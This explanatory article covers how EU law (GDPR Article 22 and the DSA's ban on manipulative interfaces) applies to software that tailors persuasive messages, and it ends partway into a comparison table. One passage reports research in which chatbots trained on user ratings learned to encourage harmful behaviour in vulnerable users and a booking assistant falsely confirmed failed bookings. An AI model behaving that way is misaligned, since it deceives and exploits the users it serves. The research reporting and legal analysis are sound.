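# Legal limits on automated influence over users: GDPR Article 22 and the Digital Services Act's rules on manipulative interfaces

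## How software tailors persuasive messages, and the EU laws it meets

Legal limits on automated influence govern how companies may use software that chooses which message, offer or post to show each person. The two most directly relevant EU laws are the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The GDPR governs the use of data about people, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without a human. The DSA governs online services that carry other people's content, and its Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. How far either law applies depends a good deal on how the software works.

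An adaptive system is software that chooses what to show each user and changes its choices as it learns from users' responses. Tailoring means choosing or wording a message using data about the person who will see it. Much of this is routine marketing. The technical paper *RIE-Greedy* (2026) introduces the problem with the example of a company deciding how often to send promotional emails, at what hour, with which offer and in what words. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) adds the choice between an email, a push notification and a card inside the app. In the system it describes, marketing staff help write the parts of possible messages, and software tries combinations of them on each user. A controlled experiment on an app's users found significant increases in several of the actions the company wanted.

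### How a contextual bandit picks a message

Engineers often treat tailoring messages as a contextual bandit problem. A contextual bandit is a method for repeatedly choosing from a fixed set of options. Each time, the system receives some facts about the situation (the context), picks one option, and records the result. It gets no information about how the other options would have done. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying machines out (exploration) and playing the best one so far (exploitation).

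*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), which tests messages that encourage people to exercise, describes the full loop. The system observes the context, which in that study includes how confident people are in their ability to act. It then picks one of four types of message, delivers it, records the outcome, and updates its estimates before the next round. It decides when to explore by drawing one plausible set of values at random from its current estimates and acting as if they were true, so it still tries options about which it has little data.

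Suppose a marketplace app has three messages for the same pair of headphones: a plain offer, "only 2 left", and "your friends bought this". The app records how users sort their search results and how they pay. Nothing in its database marks anyone as short of money. But one user in five sorts by lowest price and pays in instalments, and suppose that these are the users who are short of money. The app begins by sending each message to 2,000 users at random, with these (invented) results:

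| Message | Users who sort by price and pay in instalments | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 16 of 400 buy (4%) | 96 of 1,600 buy (6%) |
| "Only 2 left" | 36 of 400 buy (9%) | 80 of 1,600 buy (5%) |
| "Your friends bought this" | 20 of 400 buy (5%) | 128 of 1,600 buy (8%) |

From then on, the system estimates how likely each message is to get each new user to buy, and sends the one with the highest estimate. Users who sort by price get the urgency message, and the rest get the message about their friends. The system still picks at random for one user in ten, because the urgency message's four-point lead in the left-hand column is only a little over twice its standard error and could be partly luck. Every result changes the estimate slightly. For example, if the 401st user to see "only 2 left" buys, the figure rises from 9.0% to 9.2%.

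If everybody received the best single message, the one about friends, 740 out of 10,000 users would buy. With the bandit, leaving aside the random tenth, 820 would. All 80 extra purchases come from the 2,000 users who are short of money, 180 of whom buy instead of 100. A manager who looks only at the total sees an 11% rise in sales.

The pattern of pressing people who are short of money came from the data, not from a decision by anyone at the company. The engineers supplied a goal (purchases), a list of messages and some columns of data. The system cannot distinguish a user who was glad to catch a bargain from one who spent the rent money, since both count as one purchase.

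Real systems usually follow the user's interest even less closely, because companies train them on whatever they can measure quickly. Lee, Dash and Loganathan (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe a push-message system with five messages at Thumbtack, a US marketplace company. The purchase or booking such a business wants may come weeks after the message, too late to learn from, so teams train the bandit on a faster substitute. Lee and colleagues also leave open, case by case, whether a bandit improves enough on sending everyone the single best message to justify its complexity. In the headphones example, the answer depends entirely on the users who are short of money.

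### Targeting that nobody designed

The idea that an optimiser might find such strategies by itself is fairly old. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) imagined a social network's feed algorithm with the goal of selling energy drinks, which over a long enough period might discover that disturbing users' sleep works well. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) gives the general mechanism: once a vulnerable state correlates with the target, the system exploits it automatically. A feed that supplies ever more taco recipes to someone who likes tacos does no harm, while the same procedure applied to someone with depression may supply ever more depressing content. (Deliberate targeting exists too. The same paper cites a leaked Facebook document on identifying users as young as 14 who felt vulnerable.)

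The closest experimental evidence for these arguments about what could happen comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems as they might with a therapist, and 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else proper advice. This happened even when the background did not describe those users as gullible. The experiment shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce this behaviour without any instruction to manipulate users. It does not establish how often commercial systems do this, because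 another language model played the users and the chatbots were small by present standards.

Effects can also build up over time in ways that can't be seen in any single message. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, which had started a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign changed the ranking of about 0.25% of the videos recommended each day to the users involved. Their late-night and overall use both rose and stayed higher, because the recommendation software had learned from how people responded to the campaign and become better at matching videos to them. The study does not establish whether those users were worse off.

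### When a language model writes the message

A bandit picks from a list of messages that people wrote, so a company lawyer can read all three headphone messages before anyone receives them. A language model writes new text for each user, so the lawyer can at best check the model's instructions and samples of its output.

The model also adapts differently. Within a conversation, it composes each reply from everything the user has written so far. If a user mentions that payday is on Friday, the next reply may bring up paying later, even though the model itself hasn't changed and didn't learn this from earlier users. Across conversations, the developer may retrain the model on users' reactions, as in the experiment with simulated users. Companies can also combine bandits and language models. In the exercise study, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, some versions use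 a bandit to pick the type of message and a language model to write it.

Checking the output for manipulation is difficult. Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant, which learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the originals.

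### What the GDPR regulates

Since 25 May 2018, the GDPR has applied to the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An online identifier attached to a list of searches counts, even without a name. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process the data, whatever its line of business. The regulation also binds controllers outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor how people behave there.

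Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their economic situation, interests or behaviour. The marketplace's estimates of who will respond to which message clearly fit this definition. The regulation gives stronger protection to special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs and sexual orientation, but not financial hardship. Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part. It applies only if the decision has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one, meaning one that is about as serious. The main difficulty with the article is deciding whether a sales message can ever have such an effect.

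Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR, and anyone may complain to one. The national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidelines and settles disputes between authorities. The maximum fine for breaching the basic principles or people's rights, including those under Article 22, is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for lesser duties, such as record-keeping. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in a draft called the Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows as changes to the existing text. The amendments will have no legal force unless the EU's legislature adopts them.

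### What the Digital Services Act regulates

The DSA applies to certain kinds of service offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The text from the Council of the European Union defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public at their request. Social networks and marketplaces where outside sellers post listings both qualify. A retailer that sells only its own stock is generally not a platform, so it could send the same three headphone messages without being subject to Article 25.

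Article 25 of the Digital Services Act targets dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely. Other articles cover recommender systems, the automated systems platforms use to suggest or rank what users see. The Act places the heaviest duties on very large online platforms, which are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic (society-wide) risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

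According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a short public guide, the Act's rules have applied to very large platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since February 2024, with an exemption for micro and small enterprises. The country where a platform has its main establishment supervises it through a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. Only the Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms. It can also enforce the other rules against them, as can the home country if the Commission has not opened a case. The Coordinators and the Commission meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission describes as an independent advisory group.

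Before the Commission decides that a very large platform has broken the DSA, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow it to reply. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whether the Commission or a member state imposes it. Pingen (2026) reports in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission issued its first non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025, fining the social network X €120 million, partly under Article 25.

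The DSA's maximum fine is higher than the GDPR's only for companies with a turnover above roughly €333 million. A marketplace with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €40 million under the GDPR and €60 million under the DSA. With a turnover of €100 million, it risks up to €20 million under the GDPR, because the GDPR's fixed sum applies, and €6 million under the DSA.

### Which rule meets which stage

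In the headphones example, the GDPR applies mostly before the user sees anything, and the DSA mostly afterwards. The exception in Article 25(2) of the DSA complicates this division, because it removes from the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces any practice already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling.

| Stage | In the marketplace app | Main rule |
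|---|---|---|
| Data | The app records how users search and pay | GDPR Articles 5 and 6 (principles and legal grounds); Article 9 for special categories |
| Prediction | The system estimates each user's response to each message | GDPR rules on profiling, including the right under Article 21 to object to direct marketing |
| Choice | The system picks "only 2 left" with no human involved | GDPR Article 22, if the effect is serious enough; DSA Article 27 on explaining recommender systems |
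| Display | The user sees the message in the app | DSA Article 25, unless the Article 25(2) exception applies |
| Cumulative effect | Users short of money see urgency messages for months | DSA Articles 34 and 35, for very large online platforms only |

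## When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision "produces legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It therefore applies only when there is a decision, no human has a meaningful part in it, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. Such a decision is unlawful unless the person gave explicit consent, it is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it.

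Software that picks messages will usually meet the first two conditions, so most of the argument is about the third, including whether the effects of many messages should be assessed together.

### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The leading case on the word is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings on EU law bind national courts. The agency gives lenders a score for the probability that someone will repay a loan. It calculates the score by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. The headphones app does much the same with users who sort by price.

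A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

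That defence would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of her score. A lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated a score, and the agency, which does know, would owe her no explanation if the score only prepared for someone else's decision. The CJEU saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 in this way, and held that calculating the score can itself be a decision. It relied partly on Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, under which a decision "may include a measure" that affects someone.

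Calculating a score counts as a decision under Article 22 only if another firm "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judgment sets no minimum level of reliance, so it is unclear whether the calculation still counts when the score is one of several factors a loan officer weighs.

Suppose an analytics firm sells the marketplace estimates of who responds to urgency, and the app always sends the message with the highest estimate. The app then draws on the estimates about as strongly as it could, so the firm could not avoid Article 22 merely by pointing out that someone else sends the messages. There is even less room for argument if the marketplace makes its own estimates, because one company then both predicts and acts. But OQ was refused a loan, while a user who sees "only 2 left" has so far only seen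 a message, and reading "decision" broadly does not make that effect more serious.

### When human involvement is meaningful

A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 by giving a person a real part in it. The standard guidance on this is WP251, which the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under WP251, that person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output does not meet this standard.

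Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the ride-hailing company Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber's software detected the suspicious behaviour, and two employees of its risk team then had to agree to close the account, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks wages and labour law. The lower court accepted this as human intervention.

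The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers lost significant income and that Uber had no personal contact with them. The court found that Uber had not shown the employees' review to be more than "purely symbolic". So a company has to be able to show what its reviewers did, not just how many signed off.

The drivers fought over whether Article 22 applied because the right to useful information about an automated decision covers only decisions within the meaning of that article, as Metikoš (2023) explains in a commentary on the judgments. They won, but did not get the information quickly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

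On the same day in April, the Court of Appeal also ruled on more routine processes. One case concerned Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, its advance calculation of fares and its driver ratings. The other, which WageIndicator also summarises, concerned its rival Ola, including how it allocated journeys and the "fraud probability score" it gave drivers. Eight months before SCHUFA, the court classed ride assignment, price calculation, the ratings and the fraud scores as automated decisions too.

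The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the duty in Article 13 to inform people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority announced the fine on 21 August 2026. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or poor ratings, and persistently low ratings could end an account permanently. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

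Tailored messages rarely get even a symbolic human review. In the headphones app, people wrote the three messages and chose the goal, but nobody considers whether a particular user should receive a particular message. Adding an approval button would change little, because an employee who approved 10,000 messages in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.

A sales agent who reads the software's suggestion, considers the customer's circumstances and sometimes departs from the suggestion has a real part in the decision. But if agents almost always follow the suggestion, a court could treat the suggestion itself as the decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the score as the decision, so it did not ask whether anyone at the bank had looked at OQ's application.

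### How serious the effect has to be

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal position, for example by ending a contract or refusing a state benefit. A sales message doesn't do this, and a user who then buys something enters the contract by their own act. A sales message can therefore fall under Article 22 only if it has a similarly significant effect. Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions the article covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

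WP251 turns this into a test, which the draft version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) quotes. The effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". The decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person
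- in the most extreme case, exclude the person or discriminate against them

Because a potential effect is enough, nobody has to prove that the harm happened. But WP251 also requires the effect to be similar in significance to a legal effect. This is a narrower test than being "worthy of attention", since far fewer effects are comparable to losing a legal right. In its comments on the draft, Amazon (2025) complained that the EDPB had left this requirement out of a passage on removing illegal content.

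Targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold, in WP251's view. Its example is an advert for a mainstream fashion shop, aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in fashion and certain items of clothing. But it lists four factors that can lift an advert above the threshold, and the EDPB's draft repeats them. The headphones app gives a mixed result:

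| Factor | In the headphones app |
|---|---|
| How intrusive the profiling is, including tracking across websites and devices | Weak: the app uses only what people do inside it |
| What the person expects and wants | Arguable: shoppers expect offers, but perhaps not pressure chosen according to how they pay |
| How the advert reaches the person | Arguable: the message claims that stock is running out while the person is shopping |
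| Use of knowledge about the person's vulnerabilities | Strongest: the urgency message goes to users who are short of money, though the app has no record that they are |

WP251 adds that processing with little effect on most people may significantly affect vulnerable ones. It describes a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees certain adverts, takes up the offers and gets further into debt. The adverts are for online gambling in the 2017 draft and for high-interest loans in the final version. The product matters because one expensive loan can leave someone in debt for years, while buying a pair of headphones is unlikely to.

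The vulnerability factor depends on what the company knows, and the owner of the headphones app could truthfully say it never knew these users were short of money. WP251 partly answers this objection, because its example includes people who are likely, but not known, to be in financial difficulty.

Under the rules on special categories of data, it also doesn't matter whether a company was trying to obtain sensitive information, according to the EDPB's summary of CJEU case law. This helps only by analogy, since financial hardship is not a special category. Still, a company that has seen its urgency messages work on the same group for a year will find it harder to claim it didn't know than one that has just launched.

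A more basic difficulty is that the user can decline to buy. OQ could do nothing about her score, and a low score almost always led to a refusal. Most users who see "only 2 left" buy nothing, and among those who are short of money, the message produces only 5 more purchases per 100 people than the plain offer. The company can therefore argue that the buyer made the decision that mattered.

This argument goes too far if it means that no advert can ever qualify. WP251 expressly counts effects on "behaviour or choices", and those words would have little effect if a person's own choice always exempted the company. The argument is stronger if it is about the size of the effect. A message that changes the outcome for 5 people in 100 has less effect on each recipient than a score that determines the outcome for nearly everyone. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effects of tailored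 messages are.

Personalised prices are harder to ignore than messages because a shopper can only buy at the price the shop offers. WP251 accepts that such a price can have a significant effect, for instance when it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product or service. A few extra euros on headphones would not do that. The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's fares applied Article 22 to everyday prices, but those prices determined what drivers earned, so the ruling is weak support for a shopper's claim.

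### What the EDPB says about adverts and feeds

The EDPB addressed these questions again in its guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR interact. It published a draft for consultation in September 2025 and adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the national authorities on the EDPB are likely to interpret the law.

In the draft, the EDPB said that the choice to show someone a specific advert might fall under Article 22, depending on the case. It also said it could not rule out that a recommender system makes an Article 22 decision when it shows a user particular content, relying on SCHUFA's broad reading of "decision" and on the point that an effect can be economic or social as well as legal.

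Its example was a platform that recommends housing or jobs. This is probably the easiest case to defend, because someone who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it. The ranking is rather like a rejection that the person never finds out about. The example is less relevant to an ordinary social media feed, where missing any one post seldom has much effect on the user.

Businesses objected in the consultation, where companies and business associations submitted 18 of the 33 responses. IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry, asked the EDPB to state that personalised advertising is not in itself an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and called advertising fundamentally different from credit scoring or hiring. Meta, concerned mainly with the removal of harmful content, complained of an "expansive interpretation" that went far beyond the wording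 of the law. Large platforms make billions of moderation decisions, and Meta argued that these routine operations lack the effects that Article 22 requires. Civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation.

IAB Europe is right that advertising as such differs from credit scoring, but the draft did not equate them. The distinction also does not resolve the harder cases. For example, an advert for an expensive loan, targeted at people the software has identified as desperate, can lead to the kind of debt that credit rules exist to prevent.

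The final text makes some concessions. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) explains that it added a footnote to the advertising section in response to criticism of its broad reading of Article 22. It also clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks. However, the summary in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) still says that it "cannot be excluded" that a recommender system's choice of content is an Article 22 decision, notably where it can have serious consequences for individuals. Article 22 can therefore apply to a feed, but this wording gives a company little help in judging whether it applies to its own.

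### Whether small effects add up

Suppose everything the marketplace advertises costs €60. For users short of money, each urgency message then adds €3 on average (5% of €60) to what they would have spent after the plain offer. That is a much smaller effect than a refused loan. But 200 such messages in a year would add ten purchases, or €600, if they all worked as well as the first, and €120 if the average effect were a fifth as large. Whether Article 22 applies may depend on whether the effect is measured per message or over the year.

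Article 22 applies to a decision's effect on an individual ("him or her"), so effects on different people cannot be added together. A small loss for each of a million users does not meet the threshold, however large the total. The dispute is about adding up the effects on one person over time.

The wording of Article 22 favours assessing each message separately. It refers to "a decision", and the rights that come with it suit a single event. A person can ask a bank employee to review a refused loan, but it is much less clear what an employee should review after 200 messages, most of which the user ignored.

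Companies also need to know in advance whether a practice is legal. If only the combined effect of the messages counts, the first message is harmless and some later one crosses the legal threshold, but nobody can say which. The baseline for measuring that effect is also uncertain, because the user would have seen other offers anyway, some from other companies.

Adding up effects over time could also bring almost every personalised feed under Article 22. A feed that someone opens every day for years is likely to affect their behaviour, and if that were enough, most personalised feeds would need explicit consent or another exception. The DSA seems to rest on a different assumption. Its Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that uses no profiling, which would be an odd rule if the profiled version were generally illegal. This is a good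 argument against applying Article 22 to every feed, but it doesn't rule out adding up effects in some cases, because the DSA leaves the GDPR's own rules in force.

However, WP251 already considers more than a single message. Its test includes a "prolonged or permanent impact", which one advert for headphones could hardly have. In its example, the person in financial difficulty sees the adverts regularly, and the repetition helps make the effect significant. The EDPB's draft can be read either way. It tells companies to consider the characteristics of the processing, "including at the level of each individual advertisement delivery", and "including" suggests this is not the only level.

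The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola also suggest that small decisions can meet the threshold through their combined effect. A single ride or fare makes little difference to a driver's income, so the automatic assignment of rides and calculation of prices seem to meet the threshold only if their effects are counted together. However, drivers, unlike shoppers, depend on the app for their living, so a court could accept aggregation for drivers and still reject it for shoppers.

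SCHUFA involved one score and one refused loan, so the CJEU had no reason to deal with repetition, but its reasoning may still help. The Court did not want a company to escape Article 22 because the work was divided between two firms, and a company could achieve the same result by dividing one campaign of pressure into 200 small steps. How the software learns could also matter. Some systems choose today's message for its expected effect on a customer's spending over the coming months. A company that designs its software to treat the messages as one series is in a weak position to answer a customer's complaint by insisting that they are unrelated.

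A narrower reading avoids most of these problems by treating the choice to put someone in a group to be pressured as the decision, and the messages as its consequences. A court would have one decision to examine, with a lasting effect, and an employee asked to intervene could remove the person from the group. This reading fits the text of Article 22 better than adding up 200 separate decisions, and it resembles SCHUFA, where the harm followed the score.

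This argument works best when the company keeps a label such as "responds to urgency" in the user's file. A bandit algorithm may never store one. It can recalculate its estimates for every message and reach the same choice each time only because the user keeps sorting by price and paying in instalments. The company could then say that it never put anyone in a group. A court would have to decide whether a pattern that the software reliably reproduces counts as a decision, even though nobody can identify when the software made it.

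## What Article 22 requires once it applies

If a court decides that the marketplace makes an Article 22 decision when it keeps choosing urgency messages for users who are short of money, the company must show that one of three exceptions covers the decision. It must also give those users certain safeguards and, if they ask, explain how the software chose the messages. Some of these requirements may change, because the EU's legislature is considering amendments to the article.

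### Why the "right" works as a ban

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions. Some rights take effect only when a person uses them. Under the right to object to direct marketing, for instance, a company with a legal ground for its adverts may send them until the person tells it to stop. If Article 22 worked the same way, the marketplace could keep choosing urgency messages for everyone who hadn't complained. That would be nearly all its users, since they can't tell from "only 2 left" that software picked the message for them.

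The CJEU rejected this reading in SCHUFA. It called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle" and held that a company can break it even if nobody has invoked the right. The Court spent one paragraph on the point but returned to it later, explaining that scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies and the company meets the article's other requirements.

The marketplace therefore needs an exception before its software makes the first such decision, and a supervisory authority can act without a complaint.

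### Which exceptions could cover persuasion

The contract exception covers a decision that is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. Every sale is a contract, and urgency messages make sales more likely, but a sale can go ahead without one. Of the 400 users who were short of money, 16 bought the headphones after seeing the plain offer.

SCHUFA lists this exception without interpreting it. Under WP251, a decision is not necessary if the company has an effective way to reach the same goal that intrudes less on the person's privacy. Sending everyone the same plain offer is such a way to sell headphones, even if it sells fewer.

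The contract exception fits better when persuasion is the service the customer is paying for. Someone who subscribes to a coaching app may want it to work out which messages get them to exercise, and the app can't provide that service without choosing messages. The app would need a different exception to choose the messages that best discourage the same person from cancelling.

A decision is also lawful if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion, so such a law might cover a tax authority that tailors its reminders to people who pay late, but is unlikely to cover a retailer. The law must also cover the step that counts as the decision. The German court in SCHUFA doubted that Germany's rules on credit scoring did so, because they regulated the use of a score and not its calculation.

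The CJEU held that a national law under this exception may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or lacks a legal ground. It also held that such a law may not fix in advance how a company's interests weigh against those of the people it profiles.

The remaining exception is explicit consent, which a marketplace would be most likely to try. The user has to agree expressly to the automated decision itself, so accepting the general terms of use is not enough. But when someone opens an account, the software may not yet have detected that urgency works on people who sort by price and pay in instalments, so the company can't describe this pattern when it asks for consent. The user learns almost nothing from "we personalise your offers".

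After a year, the company could tell users who shop this way that they buy more than twice as often when they read that stock is running out, and ask for permission to keep showing them such messages. Few people would agree to that. But a company that has seen these results and still relies on the vague consent from sign-up will struggle to show that users knew what they were agreeing to.

Recital 71 adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding, so this is not an absolute ban. An Article 22 decision based on a 14-year-old's consent would still be hard to defend.

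### What the user can demand

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person do at least the following under Article 22(3):

- have a human at the company intervene
- put forward their own point of view
- contest the decision

If the company relies on a law instead, the CJEU held that the law itself must provide for the same things.

Human intervention takes far less staff time than the human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22, because it requires a person only for those who ask. If the marketplace sends 10,000 messages a day and one recipient in 1,000 asks for a review, one employee working an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each case. Reviewing every message would leave that employee less than three seconds for each.

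It is less obvious what the employee should do. Withdrawing one message achieves little. The user still sorts by price and pays in instalments, so the software will select another urgency message the next day. For the review to have a lasting effect, engineers would have to block urgency messages for that user or stop the software from using those two facts.

The safeguards also seem designed for complaints about errors and discrimination. Recital 71 calls on companies to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. This suits someone like OQ, who believed that some of the data SCHUFA held on her were wrong. A shopper who gives in to "only 2 left" can't point to an error, because the software predicted the purchase correctly. The shopper's complaint is that the company used an accurate prediction against the customer's interests. Article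 22 lets the shopper contest the decision but sets no standard for when the company must reverse it, so the shopper would have to rely on other rules, such as the GDPR's general requirement to process data fairly.

Article 22(4) is stricter about special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent to its use or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so the contract exception alone is not enough. The company must also have suitable safeguards in place, whether it relies on consent or on such a law.

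This limit doesn't cover financial hardship. But suppose the marketplace also sells medical supplies and gives its software each user's purchase history. The software might learn that people who buy glucose test strips respond well to urgency. The company would then be using health data to choose messages, even if nobody there had decided to target people with diabetes. To avoid this, the company would have to remove such purchases from the data beforehand and check whether other columns reveal the same information.

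### What counts as an explanation

A company that makes Article 22 decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the decisions for them. People can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it. The company must provide this information when it collects the data and again whenever a person asks for it under Article 15, the right of access.

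The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what this means. A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her too great a risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

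The firm had told CK little beyond her score and that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate, and its ruling became final. The firm gave her no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the firm had done enough.

CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the firm should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. It should also list the scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The court also noticed that the information CK had received suggested her credit was very good, even though the assessment used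 to refuse her the contract suggested she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their personal data the firm used and how these led to the result. Neither a formula nor a full description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the decision. A company owes this explanation even if its system is complicated.

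The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the firm could have told CK whether it would have rated her differently at another address. The word "actually" also means that the firm had to explain how it reached the rating behind the refusal, even if that rating differed from the one it had shown CK.

Trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the company doesn't decide by how much. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and may order full or partial disclosure. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state can't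 decide the result of that weighing in advance.

The procedure protects the individual in principle, but it is slow. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first case.

The Court assumed, without examining the question, that Article 22 applied to the €10 contract, so its ruling does not establish that small sums are enough to trigger the article. Unlike the headphones shopper, CK also lost access to a service.

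### An explanation for the headphones user

If Article 22 did apply to the marketplace, and the company relied on explicit consent, it might send the following reply to a user who asked:

> You saw "only 2 left" because our software estimated that, of three possible messages, this one was the most likely to get you to buy the headphones. It used two facts about you: you sort search results by lowest price, and you pay in instalments. Of every 100 people who do both, about 9 buy after seeing "only 2 left", about 5 after "your friends bought this", and about 4 after a plain offer. The message therefore leads about 5 in 100 people like you to buy something they would not have bought after a plain offer. If you sorted your results differently or paid in full, you would probably have seen "your friends bought this" instead. Our software will probably keep choosing messages like this for you while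 you shop the same way. You can ask a member of staff to review this, tell us why you disagree, and challenge the choice. You can also withdraw your consent at any time, and we will stop choosing messages this way.

The third paragraph uses the method the Court suggested, and the fourth covers the consequences. The software had no information that these users are short of money, so the reply doesn't mention it. If the company's analysts had worked that out, though, omitting it would make the account of the consequences misleading.

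If the company objected that its purchase rates are a trade secret, it would have to show them to the authority or court, but the user could probably have the rest of the reply in the meantime. The sentence about sorting and paying differently reveals very little that a competitor could copy.

This reply is short because the example has three messages and two relevant facts. With hundreds of columns of data, the company would have to rerun the choice with one fact changed at a time and report which changes altered the result. It would also have to keep records, because a bandit's estimates shift with every purchase and today's figures may not explain a message from last March.

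A language model that writes a new message for each user is harder to explain. The company could ask the model why it mentioned paying later, but the answer might be plausible and still have little to do with how the model produced the text. The company would get better evidence of what made the difference by removing the user's remark about payday and regenerating the message several times.

### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

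The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would rewrite the opening of Article 22 and widen the contract exception. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member state governments, still have to agree on a text.

The Council has changed its position on amending Article 22 more than once. Its first draft left the article unchanged, which European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026 the Council's Presidency, then held by Cyprus, reintroduced a milder amendment. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), sets out what the Presidency kept and what it moved.

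| | Current text | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, April 2026 |
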